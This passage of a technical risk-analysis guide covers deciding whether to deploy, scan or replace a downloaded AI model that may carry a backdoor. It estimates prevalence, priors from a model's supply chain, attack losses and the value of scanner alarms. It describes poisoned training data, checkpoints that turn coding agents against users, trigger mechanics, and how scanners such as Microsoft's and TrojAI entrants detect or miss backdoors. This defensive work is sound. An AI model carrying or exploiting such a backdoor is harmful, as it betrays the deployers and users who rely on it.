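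Malicious code in a model file is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights, though. An attacker can tamper with either the code that comes with a model or the weights (The Hacker News, 2026). Some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, and a malware scanner can look for it as it would in any other software. A backdoor in the weights is a pattern in billions of ordinary-looking numbers, with no suspicious commands for the scanner to find, so the scanner's hit rate on backdoors is close to zero. JFrog would probably have counted about 400 malicious files whether 0% or 5% of the models had a backdoor in their weights.

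The sample is also wrong for estimating a company's risk, because a company probably picks a well-known model rather than a random one from a million uploads. The malicious share of uploads could be very different from the malicious share of downloads.

Lists of known incidents have similar problems. Verma and Patel's real-world cases include malicious files on Hugging Face in 2024 and the 2022 hijacking of a software package that PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit, depended on. Neither is a backdoor in a model's weights. A 2023 entry comes closer, describing attackers who exploited weaknesses in online repositories of packaged software to distribute an unspecified number of "backdoored models". But Verma and Patel also use "backdoor" for malicious code that runs when a model loads, so this may be another case of infected files.

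Even a well-documented case wouldn't establish how common backdoors are, because that requires knowing how many models were examined and how they were chosen. Suppose investigators confirm three backdoored models next year. If they had examined models chosen at random, the estimated prevalence would be 3% for a sample of 100 and 0.0003% for a sample of a million. If they had examined only models already under suspicion, the result would be almost no help in estimating the prevalence among other models.

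There are probably more cases than the known ones. A company whose coding model has planted a security hole may fix the hole and assume it was an ordinary mistake.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose somebody takes a random sample of n models, checks them with a real backdoor detector, and finds no backdoors. If the detector never misses, all n models are clean. The chance of drawing n clean models is (1 − p)^n, which gets small when p is large. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the highest value still allowed is the one where

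(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. So the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean models, the upper bound on p is 0.3%.

Real detectors do miss. If a detector flags only a share h of backdoored models, the chance that a randomly chosen model has a backdoor and the detector flags it is ph. The chance of finding nothing in n models is then (1 − ph)^n, and the bound becomes

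p ≈ 3/(nh).

For 1,000 models with no backdoor found, the hit rate makes a great deal of difference:

| Hit rate, h | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 0.375% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.3% or lower | None |

Even a large sample gives a weak bound if the detector is very poor. If a detector catches only one backdoor in 100,000, a million clean results would still leave an upper bound of about 30% on the backdoor rate.

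The hit rate is itself uncertain, because researchers measure it on backdoors that they or their colleagues made. AI News reports that Microsoft tested its scanner on 47 deliberately backdoored models. By the rule of three, even a scanner that caught all 47 could have a true miss rate of up to about 6%, and that figure would hold only for similar backdoors. Some tests also give the defender information that a surveyor of public models wouldn't have. For example, the defender in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* already knows what the attacker is trying to make the model do. A hit rate measured that way is probably higher than a general survey would achieve.

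A useful survey would cost about $2.8 million. At the worked case's hit rate of 80%, lowering the upper bound to the break-even probability of 0.20% would require scanning 1,875 models and finding no backdoors. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the scanner would flag about 94 of them even if all were clean. Investigating those alarms would cost about $1.9 million, and the scans would cost another $0.9 million. No single company would spend that much to decide about one model, but a site that hosts models or a group of companies that use them might.

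The result would still apply only to the kind of model sampled. If all 1,875 came from well-known developers, the bound would be little help with an anonymous upload. The bound is also an upper limit rather than an estimate. A company that puts 0.3% into its expected-loss calculation because 1,000 models came back clean is using the highest value the evidence allows, and the true rate could be far lower.

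### Building a prior from the model's history

Without usable counts, a company can estimate p from smaller judgements about the model's history. It first lists everyone who could have altered the model before it arrived: people who contributed training data, the developer's staff, anyone who later fine-tuned it, and anyone who could change the stored file. For each group, the company estimates how likely it is that someone hostile had the opportunity to plant a backdoor, that they planted one, and that it still works in the downloaded version.

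Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of a backdoor by that route. Suppose the company thinks there is a 2% chance that somebody has planted enough poisoned documents in a model's public training data, and a 10% chance that the resulting backdoor would survive the developer's later training. That route contributes 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2%. The results from Souly and colleagues are a reason not to make the 2% much smaller just because the model is large, but they are much less useful for estimating the 10%.

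If the routes are independent and have probabilities a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₖ, the model's prior probability is

p = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₖ).

When each party that handled a model had only a small chance of adding a backdoor, the prior probability that the model has one is close to the sum of those chances. If five parties handled the model and each had a 0.2% chance of adding a backdoor, the prior probability is about 1%.

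The next table applies the method to two models that the company might download. The first comes directly from a well-known developer and has a valid signature. The second is a fine-tuned version of the first, uploaded by an anonymous user without a signature. All the figures are invented, and each is a range because nobody could justify a single number.

| Route | Developer's release | Anonymous fine-tune |
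|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public data in the original model | 0.01% to 0.5% | 0.01% to 0.5% |
| An insider or intruder at the original developer | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Poisoned data that the fine-tuner used unknowingly | Does not apply | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| The fine-tuner planted it | Does not apply | 0.4% to 8% |
| Someone altered the file afterwards | Close to zero | 0.03% to 0.4% |
| Combined | 0.02% to 0.6% | 0.5% to 9.4% |

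The fine-tuned model has nearly all the risks of the original, plus some of its own. Fine-tuning might weaken an existing backdoor, but a company shouldn't count on it. Most of the difference comes from the fine-tuner, who had complete control of the weights and whose motives nobody knows. If the fine-tuner were a named company with a reputation to lose and customers who could sue it, the range in that row would be much lower.

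In the worked case, the range for the developer's model includes 0.20%, the break-even probability between deploying and scanning. The range for the anonymous model includes 4.0%, the break-even probability between scanning and repairing. The company may not know p to within a factor of ten for either model, but it has already narrowed its four options to two for each.

The upper ends of the combined ranges are probably too high, because the routes are unlikely to all be as dangerous as the company fears. The routes may not be independent either. A fine-tuner who is careless about data may also be careless about who can change the file.

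A company that does its own fine-tuning also needs a row for its training data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) covers both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) as ways to turn coding agents against their users. Starting from a trustworthy model removes the danger of a poisoned checkpoint, but the company could still fine-tune on a poisoned dataset.

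Evidence about the model's history should change the rows it concerns. If the developer's release has a valid signature, the last row falls close to zero, but the first two don't change. Comparing the anonymous model with the original can help detect edits like Lazarus. According to Help Net Security, ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few groups of weights. A backdoor the fine-tuner trained in with poisoned examples would probably be harder to spot this way, because its changes would be mixed with those of ordinary fine-tuning.

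Verma and Patel say that many public models come without information about their training data or tuning, that developers rarely sign them, and that a signature doesn't always cover the weights. Honest uploaders often leave out this information and the signature, so their absence is only weak evidence of a backdoor. It mainly leaves the company with less information, so the range for the probability of a backdoor should be wider.

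Most of the numbers in such a table have to come from people's judgement, which expert elicitation collects in a structured way. The company asks several experts to estimate each route separately, giving a low figure, a high figure and a best guess. They answer on their own before any discussion, so that the first or most senior person to speak doesn't pull everyone else towards one number. Experts often give ranges that are too narrow, so it also helps to ask them some questions with known answers.

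The experts will disagree, and the method of combining their answers can change the decision. Suppose three experts put the anonymous model's prior probability at 0.5%, 2% and 9%. The median is 2%, but the average is 3.8%. If the company trusts the three equally, it should use the average, because each option's expected loss in the worked case is linear in p. Scanning is the cheapest option at both 2% and 3.8%. If the most pessimistic expert had answered 10%, the median would still have been 2%, but the average would have been 4.2%, where repair is cheapest.

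One person's answer can therefore change the decision, but at 4.2% repairing is only about $350 cheaper than scanning, so the company would lose very little by choosing wrongly. If a company's experts can't agree on any figure, it could instead calculate how likely a backdoor would have to be to justify the price of replacing the model.

Any of these estimates can become outdated, partly because attackers choose which models to target. A confirmed backdoor in a popular model should also raise p for every model built on it.

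### Behaviour that nobody planted

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoor-like behaviour, in which a model behaves badly under particular conditions, can result from an accident in development as well as from malicious activity.

A developer who trains a coding model to avoid a politically sensitive subject may accidentally make it write less secure code whenever a prompt mentions that subject. To an outsider, this could look like a backdoor with a political trigger. The strength of the effect is weak evidence of whether it is an accident or a backdoor. AISLE's backdoored models inserted malicious code every time, whereas an accident might only make bad code somewhat more common, but an attacker could deliberately make a backdoor fire only some of the time.

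Planted and accidental backdoors can both cause the deployer a loss, so the estimate should include both, but with different inputs. An attacker who planted a backdoor knows the trigger and can plan an attack around it. If nobody knows about an accidental backdoor, the loss depends on how often ordinary users trigger it by chance and how much harm results. An accidental backdoor is also much less likely to do something as useful to an attacker as running a chosen command.

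The simplest solution is to keep p for planted backdoors and add a separate term for accidental ones, with its own probability and loss. The company then has to apply the same definition of a backdoor to its scanner's results. If the scanner flags an accidental trigger that the company doesn't count as a backdoor, the alarm is false and counts toward f. If the company does count it, the model counts toward p and the alarm toward h. An estimate that leaves accidental backdoors out of p but counts their detection in h will make the scanner look better than it is.

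## How much would a successful attack cost?

In the worked case, a company that deploys a backdoored model has an expected loss of qL, or $1,000,000. The attack success rate that researchers measure in the laboratory is only one part of q.

### From a trigger to a loss

Five things have to happen before a backdoor costs the company money. To find q, the company estimates the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier steps have already happened, and multiplies the results. These invented values give roughly the 0.2 in the worked case:

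| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone gets a triggered input to the model | 0.40 |
| The backdoor fires | 0.99 |
| A person or program acts on the output | 0.80 |
| Nobody stops the damage in time | 0.70 |
| The damage costs the company something | 0.90 |

0.40 × 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.1996

The 0.99 is the attack success rate. A backdoor that works 99% of the time in the laboratory has about a 20% chance of causing a loss here. Raising the success rate to 100% would hardly change q, but halving any of the other four probabilities would halve it. A low success rate gives less protection than it seems, because the attacker may be able to try again. At a 50% success rate, three independent attempts would trigger the backdoor at least once 87.5% of the time.

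The first probability depends mostly on who can send inputs to the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) suggests barriers such as requiring users to sign up with a credit card. That requirement wouldn't help against a backdoor like AISLE's, because ordinary work on the Linux kernel triggers it.

Attackers may also have an easier way to do the same damage. Raff and colleagues give the example of someone who alters a medical scan so that a model gets the diagnosis wrong. Anyone with that much access could change the patient's record instead. If an attacker would cause the same loss without the backdoor, removing it saves the company very little.

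Attacks also tend to work less well outside the laboratory. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything about it. That result isn't specific to backdoors, and the drop may be smaller for them because someone who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger.

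A company that reacts quickly may limit the damage without preventing it, which lowers L but doesn't change q. According to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), good detection and response can reduce the cost of an insurance claim by a factor of 1,000. That is presumably the best case, but it shows that L depends on the company as well as the attacker.

### What the model has permission to do

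The same backdoored model could cause minor harm in one product and severe harm in another. The losses below are invented, and the last one is the L from the worked case.

| Deployment | What the model can do | What a successful attack might do | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sorts support emails | Choose a label | Send emails to the wrong team | $20,000 |
| Chat assistant | Write text for customers to read | Give harmful advice or false promises | $300,000 |
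| Coding agent with system access | Run commands, read files and change code | Steal data, shut down servers or add a security hole to a product | $5,000,000 |

If q is 0.2 for all three, the email classifier has a qL of $4,000. Repairing it would cost $8,000 in lost accuracy, so on these figures the company should keep using the classifier even if it knows there is a backdoor.

Classifiers aren't always this harmless. The harm depends on what the rest of the system does with the label, and a classifier that approves loans controls money. Raff and colleagues point out that an ordinary borrower whom the model approves by mistake may repay the loan, or a court may make them. An attacker, however, may have already moved the money to a country that won't help recover it. A deliberate error can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one, so a company shouldn't base L on the cost of ordinary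 errors.

A company can lower L without knowing anything about p. Suppose removing the coding agent's access to customer data and production servers reduces L from $5 million to $500,000. The expected loss of deploying the model then falls by 90% at every prior probability. It falls from $1,000 to $100 when p is 0.1%, and from $100,000 to $10,000 when p is 10%.

Restrictions usually make an agent less useful, and the company needs a rough idea of p to decide how much usefulness to give up. If p is 1%, the restrictions are worth up to $9,000 to a company that would otherwise deploy the model as it is, and up to $3,130 to one that would otherwise scan it. They also limit the damage from ordinary mistakes and from attacks that don't need a backdoor, so they would have some value even if p were zero.

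The restrictions also make scanning less worthwhile. With L at $500,000, repairing a model with a confirmed backdoor has an expected loss of $18,000, so the company would no longer pay $60,000 to replace it. Scanning is now cheaper than deploying only when p is above about 3.0%, up from 0.20%.

Some evidence from other kinds of attack suggests that the cost depends heavily on access. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest cyber incidents that affected several organisations. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, which accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. Cyentia advises looking at what access and data each partner has, as well as whether the partner is secure. The same advice makes sense for a downloaded model.

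### What to include, and whose loss to count

According to Breier and colleagues, the longer-term costs of an attack on a machine-learning system include repairing computer systems, revenue lost during downtime, missed business, lost customers, legal fees and fines. Downtime can be the largest of these. Allianz reports that business interruption makes up more than half the value of cyber insurance claims.

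Breier and colleagues also include the fall in the company's market value. A company that adds this to the other items will probably count some costs twice, because the fall partly reflects the lost sales and fines that investors expect.

The deployer's L includes harm to other people only if the deployer pays for it. Suppose the coding agent adds a security hole to a product, and response and downtime cost the company $3 million. Its customers lose $20 million in total, but their contracts let them recover only $2 million. The company loses $5 million, as in the worked case. Society loses $23 million, because the $2 million in compensation moves part of the loss from the customers to the company. A fine also adds to the company's loss but not to society's, because the government receives what the company pays.

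This difference can change the decision. With L at $23 million, scanning is cheaper than deploying without a scan when p is above about 0.04%. If p is 0.1%, the company saves money by skipping the scan, but society would be better off if the company paid for one. Insurance can widen the gap because it reduces the company's loss without reducing the customers'.

### What breaches have cost

A company with no incidents of its own might start from IBM's annual study of data breaches. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and the average breach cost $4.99 million (main results in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026)). This is close to the $5 million in the worked case only by coincidence.

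More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were weaknesses in the surrounding systems, such as compromised plug-ins and badly configured cloud services. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) also puts the average cost of model inversion attacks, which extract information about a model's training data, at $6 million, but that figure is a poor guide to the cost of a backdoor that shuts down servers.

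IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* leaves out very small and very large breaches. The ones it covers exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records. Its cost figures rely on estimates from people at each company and on an extrapolated value for lost customers. IBM acknowledges that the sample isn't scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and that it probably leans towards organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes. *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, avoided running a new survey because surveys on this subject get poor response rates and participants often don't know what an attack cost.

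An expected loss has to include the largest breaches, though leaving them out makes sense when describing a typical breach. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) includes them in its analysis of publicly recorded losses. For incidents from 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, about 23 times as much. The top 5% of incidents each cost more than $32 million. A company that used the median for L would badly underestimate its expected loss.

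Larger companies lost much more. Among companies with revenue below $100 million, the median loss was $357,000 and the 95th percentile was $9.1 million. Among those with revenue above $10 billion, the median was $2.2 million and the 95th percentile was $266.2 million. Cyentia considers its estimates conservative because public records often omit indirect costs. But the records also omit small incidents that nobody reports, which raises the averages.

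Insurance claims show a similar pattern. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), only 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% from larger companies. A smaller company should therefore have a specific reason for setting L at $5 million, such as an agent that can access all its servers.

### When one outcome in a thousand supplies most of the mean

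So far L has been a single number, but a successful attack could have many outcomes, and L is their average. In the following invented example, the average is exactly $5 million:

| Outcome of a successful attack | Probability | Loss | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company contains it | 90% | $1 million | $900,000 |
| Serious damage | 9.9% | $10 million | $990,000 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $3.11 billion | $3,110,000 |

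The catastrophe accounts for 62% of the average loss, L. If p is 1%, the catastrophe has an overall probability of only 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.001, or 2 in a million, but it contributes $6,220 of the $10,000 expected loss of deploying the model. Leaving the catastrophe out would reduce L to $1.89 million. Repairing a model with a confirmed backdoor would then have an expected loss of $45,800, less than the $60,000 for a replacement. The break-even probability between deploying and scanning would rise from 0.20% to about 0.60%.

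Past incidents may not reveal an outcome this rare. A record of 100 successful attacks would contain no catastrophe about 90% of the time, and even a record of 1,000 would contain none about 37% of the time. The average recorded loss would then be far too low, and nothing in the data would indicate this.

Real cyber losses look something like this. Carrier Management (2025) reports that claims in the NetDiligence study ranged from under $1,000 to over $500 million. Eight of the 9,171 claims in the financial analysis, or about 1 in 1,100, were above $100 million. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) covers 3,792 incidents with known losses. For malicious data breaches, the mean loss was $24.94 million and the median was $0.53 million.

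Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, and they describe the tail with an exponent, τ. For large losses,

Pr[loss > x] ∝ x^(−τ).

When τ is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Losses between $10 million and $100 million then add as much to the mean as losses between $1 million and $10 million, and so does every tenfold range above them. When τ is below 1, each range adds more than the one before, so the mean grows without limit.

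Researchers disagree about whether the exponent is above or below 1. Malavasi and colleagues got typical estimates below 0.5 and concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) puts the exponent between 1 and 2. In that range, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so an average of past losses converges very slowly.

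No company has an infinite expected loss, because it can't lose more than it owns, but that limit can affect the expected loss more than anything in the data. Suppose every loss is at least $100,000 and τ is 0.5. The median loss is $400,000. If the company can lose at most $10 million, the mean is $1.9 million. If it can lose up to $1 billion, the mean is $19.9 million, although the median is the same. The company's customers and creditors have to bear any losses above its limit.

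A common alternative is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes fitting one to published figures such as Cyentia's, then simulating many incidents to find the chance that a loss exceeds any given amount. The paper warns that this approach understates the extreme tail, and Cyentia's figures suggest the same. A log-normal curve with their median of $603,000 and 95th percentile of $32 million has a mean of about $11 million, but the reported mean was $14 million. Whichever curve a company chooses, it should check how much of L comes from losses larger than any in its data.

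### When many companies use the same model

Suppose the assumptions of the worked case, with a prior probability of 1%, apply to each of 1,000 companies. Their combined expected loss is $10 million. If they all use unrelated models and the attacks are independent, about two companies will suffer a successful attack, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000.

If they all use the same model, there is a 1% chance that they all have the same backdoor, in which case an average of 200 companies lose $5 million each, for a total of $1 billion. Otherwise, none of them loses anything to a backdoor. The combined expected loss is still $10 million, but an insurer that covers all 1,000 companies now needs enough money to cover a $1 billion loss.

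This could matter to individual companies as well as to the insurer, because each company's expected loss may be more than $10,000. L may rise above $5 million when 200 companies are under attack at once, because they would compete for the same investigators and some would be each other's suppliers. A widely used model also offers an attacker more to gain, which could raise p and q.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, study events like this using insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They define a cyber catastrophe as an event that causes at least $1 billion in economic losses across several organisations. One of their four examples is the CrowdStrike incident, in which a security company's product update affected many of its customers. That was an accident, but a backdoor in a popular model could spread in much the same way.

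They found more than 150 smaller events in the claims and used the number of victims as a proxy for losses. Each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times rarer, an exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85. By extrapolation, they expect an event 100 times the size of the largest one in their data about every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion. Five years of claims are weak evidence for how often something happens over two centuries, especially if companies come to depend on a handful of AI models. For comparison, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* gives a median cost of $90 million for extreme incidents that affect several organisations.

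### A near miss

The largest potential losses may never appear in these datasets. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, investigated why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. The backdoor was in ordinary software rather than a model, but it had a similar kind of trigger. Someone with a particular secret key could have run commands on affected servers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning trust within the project. When Freund found the backdoor, it had reached some test versions of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

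Nobody has confirmed that the backdoor was ever used, so the recorded loss is little more than the time people spent removing it. To estimate what it might have cost, an analyst has to guess the chance that it would have reached stable versions unnoticed, the chance that the attacker would then have used it widely, and the damage. An attacker who wanted to spy on a few targets would have done far less damage than one who wanted to shut down as many servers as possible. One analyst might choose 10%, 5% and $1 billion, which gives an expected loss of $5 million. Another might choose 80%, 50% and $100 billion, which gives $40 billion. The second estimate is 8,000 times the first, and it would be hard to show that either is unreasonable.

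A company estimating its own L would do better to count near misses separately. Recording the XZ Utils backdoor as a loss of zero would make backdoors look less damaging than they are, because the loss was small mostly by luck.

### Scoring damage without a price

*RMF* (Schröder and Breier, 2024) tries to measure the risk from attacks such as backdoors without putting a price on it. Its Risk Measurement Framework scores the damage to a model and the attacker's effort separately. To test the framework, Schröder and Breier poisoned half of the training images for a network that classifies German road signs. The network's accuracy fell from 94% to 6%, and three related measures fell to 2% or less.

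The paper calculates a damage score by subtracting each of the four poisoned results from 1 and adding up the differences. It reports a score of 4.62, but its published results give 3.89, and four numbers between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 4. Even a correct score would describe only what happened to the network's answers. It would be the same whether the network sorted holiday photographs or helped to drive a car, although L would be very different.

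They measured effort as 21 attack steps, 1,037 seconds, and the processor use and graphics memory required, but found no consistent way to combine these into one number. They rated the overall risk as critical, but acknowledged that they couldn't present it plausibly because they had no comparable data from other attacks or from networks with defences. They suggest that with enough such data, one could build a risk matrix that ranks attacks. A company would still have to work out what each attack would cost it.

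## How much does a backdoor scan tell you?

Suppose the company in the worked case puts the prior probability of a backdoor at 1%, and the scan raises an alarm. The model is still probably clean. Out of 10,000 models like this one, 100 have backdoors, and the scanner flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean models, which is 495. So 80 of the 575 flagged models, or 13.9%, have backdoors. The other 9,425 models pass, and 20 of them, or 0.21%, have backdoors.

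This is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence. In symbols, with a vertical bar for "given",

P(backdoor | alarm) = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

P(backdoor | pass) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The arithmetic is easier with odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies the odds by h/f, which is 0.8/0.05 = 16, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f), or about 0.21. These multipliers, called likelihood ratios, compare how often backdoored and clean models give the same result. After an alarm, the odds are therefore 16 to 99, which is again a probability of 13.9%.

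The likelihood ratios stay the same whatever the prior probability, but the conclusion doesn't:

| Prior probability | After an alarm | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 13.9% | 0.21% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 17.4% |

### The base-rate problem

If a scanner catches 80% of backdoors and has a 5% false-alarm rate, a model it flags is still probably clean if backdoors are rare enough. Ignoring how rare they are is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson made this point about intrusion detection in 1999. The simulated military network described earlier had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. A detector that caught all 43 and had a false-alarm rate of only 1% would also have raised about 6,600 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 150 would have been real.

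When backdoors are rare, the probability of a backdoor after an alarm depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f. In the worked case, increasing the hit rate from 80% to 100% would raise that probability only from 13.9% to 16.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 44.7%. The probability after a pass depends more on the hit rate. A perfect hit rate would reduce it from 0.21% to zero, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would barely change it.

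A second scanner can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 16 again, raising the probability to 72%. Running the same scanner twice usually adds very little, because whatever caused a mistake the first time is still there.

### Where to set the alarm threshold

Many scanners give each model a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a model is flagged. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models.

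The best threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. In the worked case, a false alarm costs I, which is $20,000. A missed backdoor has an expected cost of qL, or $1,000,000, while a caught one costs I + S, or $80,000, for an investigation and a new model. The extra cost of a miss is therefore

M = qL − I − S = $920,000.

Let P be the probability of a backdoor once the company has seen the score. Investigating saves M if there is a backdoor and wastes I if there isn't, so it is worthwhile when PM > (1 − P)I. Here, P must be above about 2.13%.

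To turn this into a rule about scores, let R be the likelihood ratio of a particular score: how common it is among backdoored models, divided by how common it is among clean ones. The odds after seeing the score are R times the prior odds, so the company should investigate when

R > (1 − p)I / (pM).

At a prior probability of 1%, R has to be above 2.15 to justify an investigation. At 0.3% it has to be above 7.2, and at 3% only above 0.70. So when p is 3%, the company should investigate even some models whose scores are slightly more typical of clean models than of backdoored ones.

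Suppose the company can choose between three settings of the same scanner. All three are invented, and the medium setting is the one used in the worked case.

| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss at p = 0.3% | At p = 1% | At p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 1% | $2,043 | $5,178 | $14,134 |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | $2,289 | $4,130 | $9,390 |
| Loose | 90% | 17% | $4,406 | $5,586 | $8,958 |

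Each setting has the lowest expected loss at one of the three prior probabilities. With the strict setting, scanning has a lower expected loss than deploying without a scan when p is above about 0.13%, instead of 0.20%.

### Youden's J

Researchers often choose a threshold without using a prior probability or any costs. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, study a consumer protection authority that pays a company to train an image classifier and then checks the result for a backdoor. The backdoors are "semantic", meaning that a natural kind of input sets them off, such as pictures of an unrelated object, instead of an added mark. The authority trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored classifiers of its own for comparison. It scores the purchased classifier by how differently it behaves from the clean ones, and sets the threshold to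 maximise Youden's J:

J = h − f.

A detector that guesses at random has a J of 0, and a perfect one has a J of 1.

The threshold with the lowest expected loss is the one that maximises

pMh − (1 − p)If.

This is a multiple of h − f only when pM = (1 − p)I, that is, when the cost of a miss times the probability that the model is backdoored equals the cost of a false alarm times the probability that it is clean. In the worked case, this happens at a prior probability of 2.13%. At 1%, the weighted cost of false alarms is more than twice that of misses ($19,800 against $9,200), so the best threshold is generally stricter than the one that maximises J.

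The three settings above have J values of 0.59, 0.75 and 0.73, so a company that maximised J would always choose the medium one. That is the right choice at a prior of 1%, but it costs an extra $246 at 0.3% and $432 at 3%. These losses are small, and J is a reasonable default for someone who has no idea of p or the costs. The loss would be larger if the company's prior were much further from 2.13%, or if a scanner's settings differed more. Berta and colleagues say that an authority could replace J with another measure that suits its preferences.

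### What a scanner's test results establish

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft scanner in detail. The scanner needs a language model's weights, but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects its output under 510 sampling settings. It then looks for recurring strings and tests whether each could be part of a trigger. A likely trigger makes the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough. When it flags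 a model, it also gives investigators a candidate trigger to test.

Of the 47 backdoored models in the test, 41 gave the same fixed reply to the same trigger, and the scanner flagged 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year, and the scanner flagged five of those. The hit rate also varied by type of model. The scanner caught all 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model.

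None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm. By the same 5% convention as in the rule of three, this result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 21%, which leaves both 1% and 21% possible. With a hit rate of 88% and a prior probability of 1%, an alarm would mean a 47% chance of a backdoor if the false-alarm rate were 1%, but only a 4% chance if it were 21%.

To show that f is below 5%, a tester would need to scan at least 59 clean models without a false alarm. At $500 each, the scans would cost $29,500, which is too much for a company vetting one model.

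This test included clean models, but *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) observes that researchers evaluate almost all defences only on backdoored models and don't report how often the defences flag clean ones. Without that rate, f, a user can't work out how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor.

### TrojAI's results

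The TrojAI programme ran the largest set of public tests. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, which might have let them gradually tune their detectors to the hidden models. The organisers kept another set of models in reserve to check for this.

The main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Reese and colleagues report these results for the programme's two main approaches:

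| Task | Approach | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020 to early 2021 | Trigger inversion, best team in each of four rounds | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Malware detection, three rounds | Weight analysis | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Language models, 2024 | Trigger inversion, two teams | 1.00 |

AUC doesn't depend on the share of models with backdoors, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. But it summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a deployer can't work out the hit rate h and false-alarm rate f at a particular threshold from it. Two detectors with the same AUC can have quite different hit rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

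A deployer also shouldn't treat a detector's score as the probability of a backdoor. The organisers originally graded teams on their detectors' probabilities, but switched to AUC because the probabilities were poorly calibrated. In the 2024 language-model round, two teams ranked the models perfectly, yet their probabilities scored no better than if they had given the right answer about 75% every time. Even a well-calibrated score would be calibrated to the share of backdoored models in the test. BAIT's developers, whose detector was one of the two with a perfect AUC in that round, also tested it on 125 language models, about half of which had backdoors. In a collection like that, an alarm from the worked case's scanner would be right 94% of the time, compared with 13.9% at a prior probability of 1%.

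The perfect score is surprising, because Reese and colleagues also call language models an unsolved security problem. Much of the difference is probably due to the test models, whose triggers and replies were fixed sentences. The programme's warning is about subtler triggers, such as abstract concepts. BAIT is also designed for fixed replies. It looks for an opening word after which the model assigns unusually high probability to a whole sentence.

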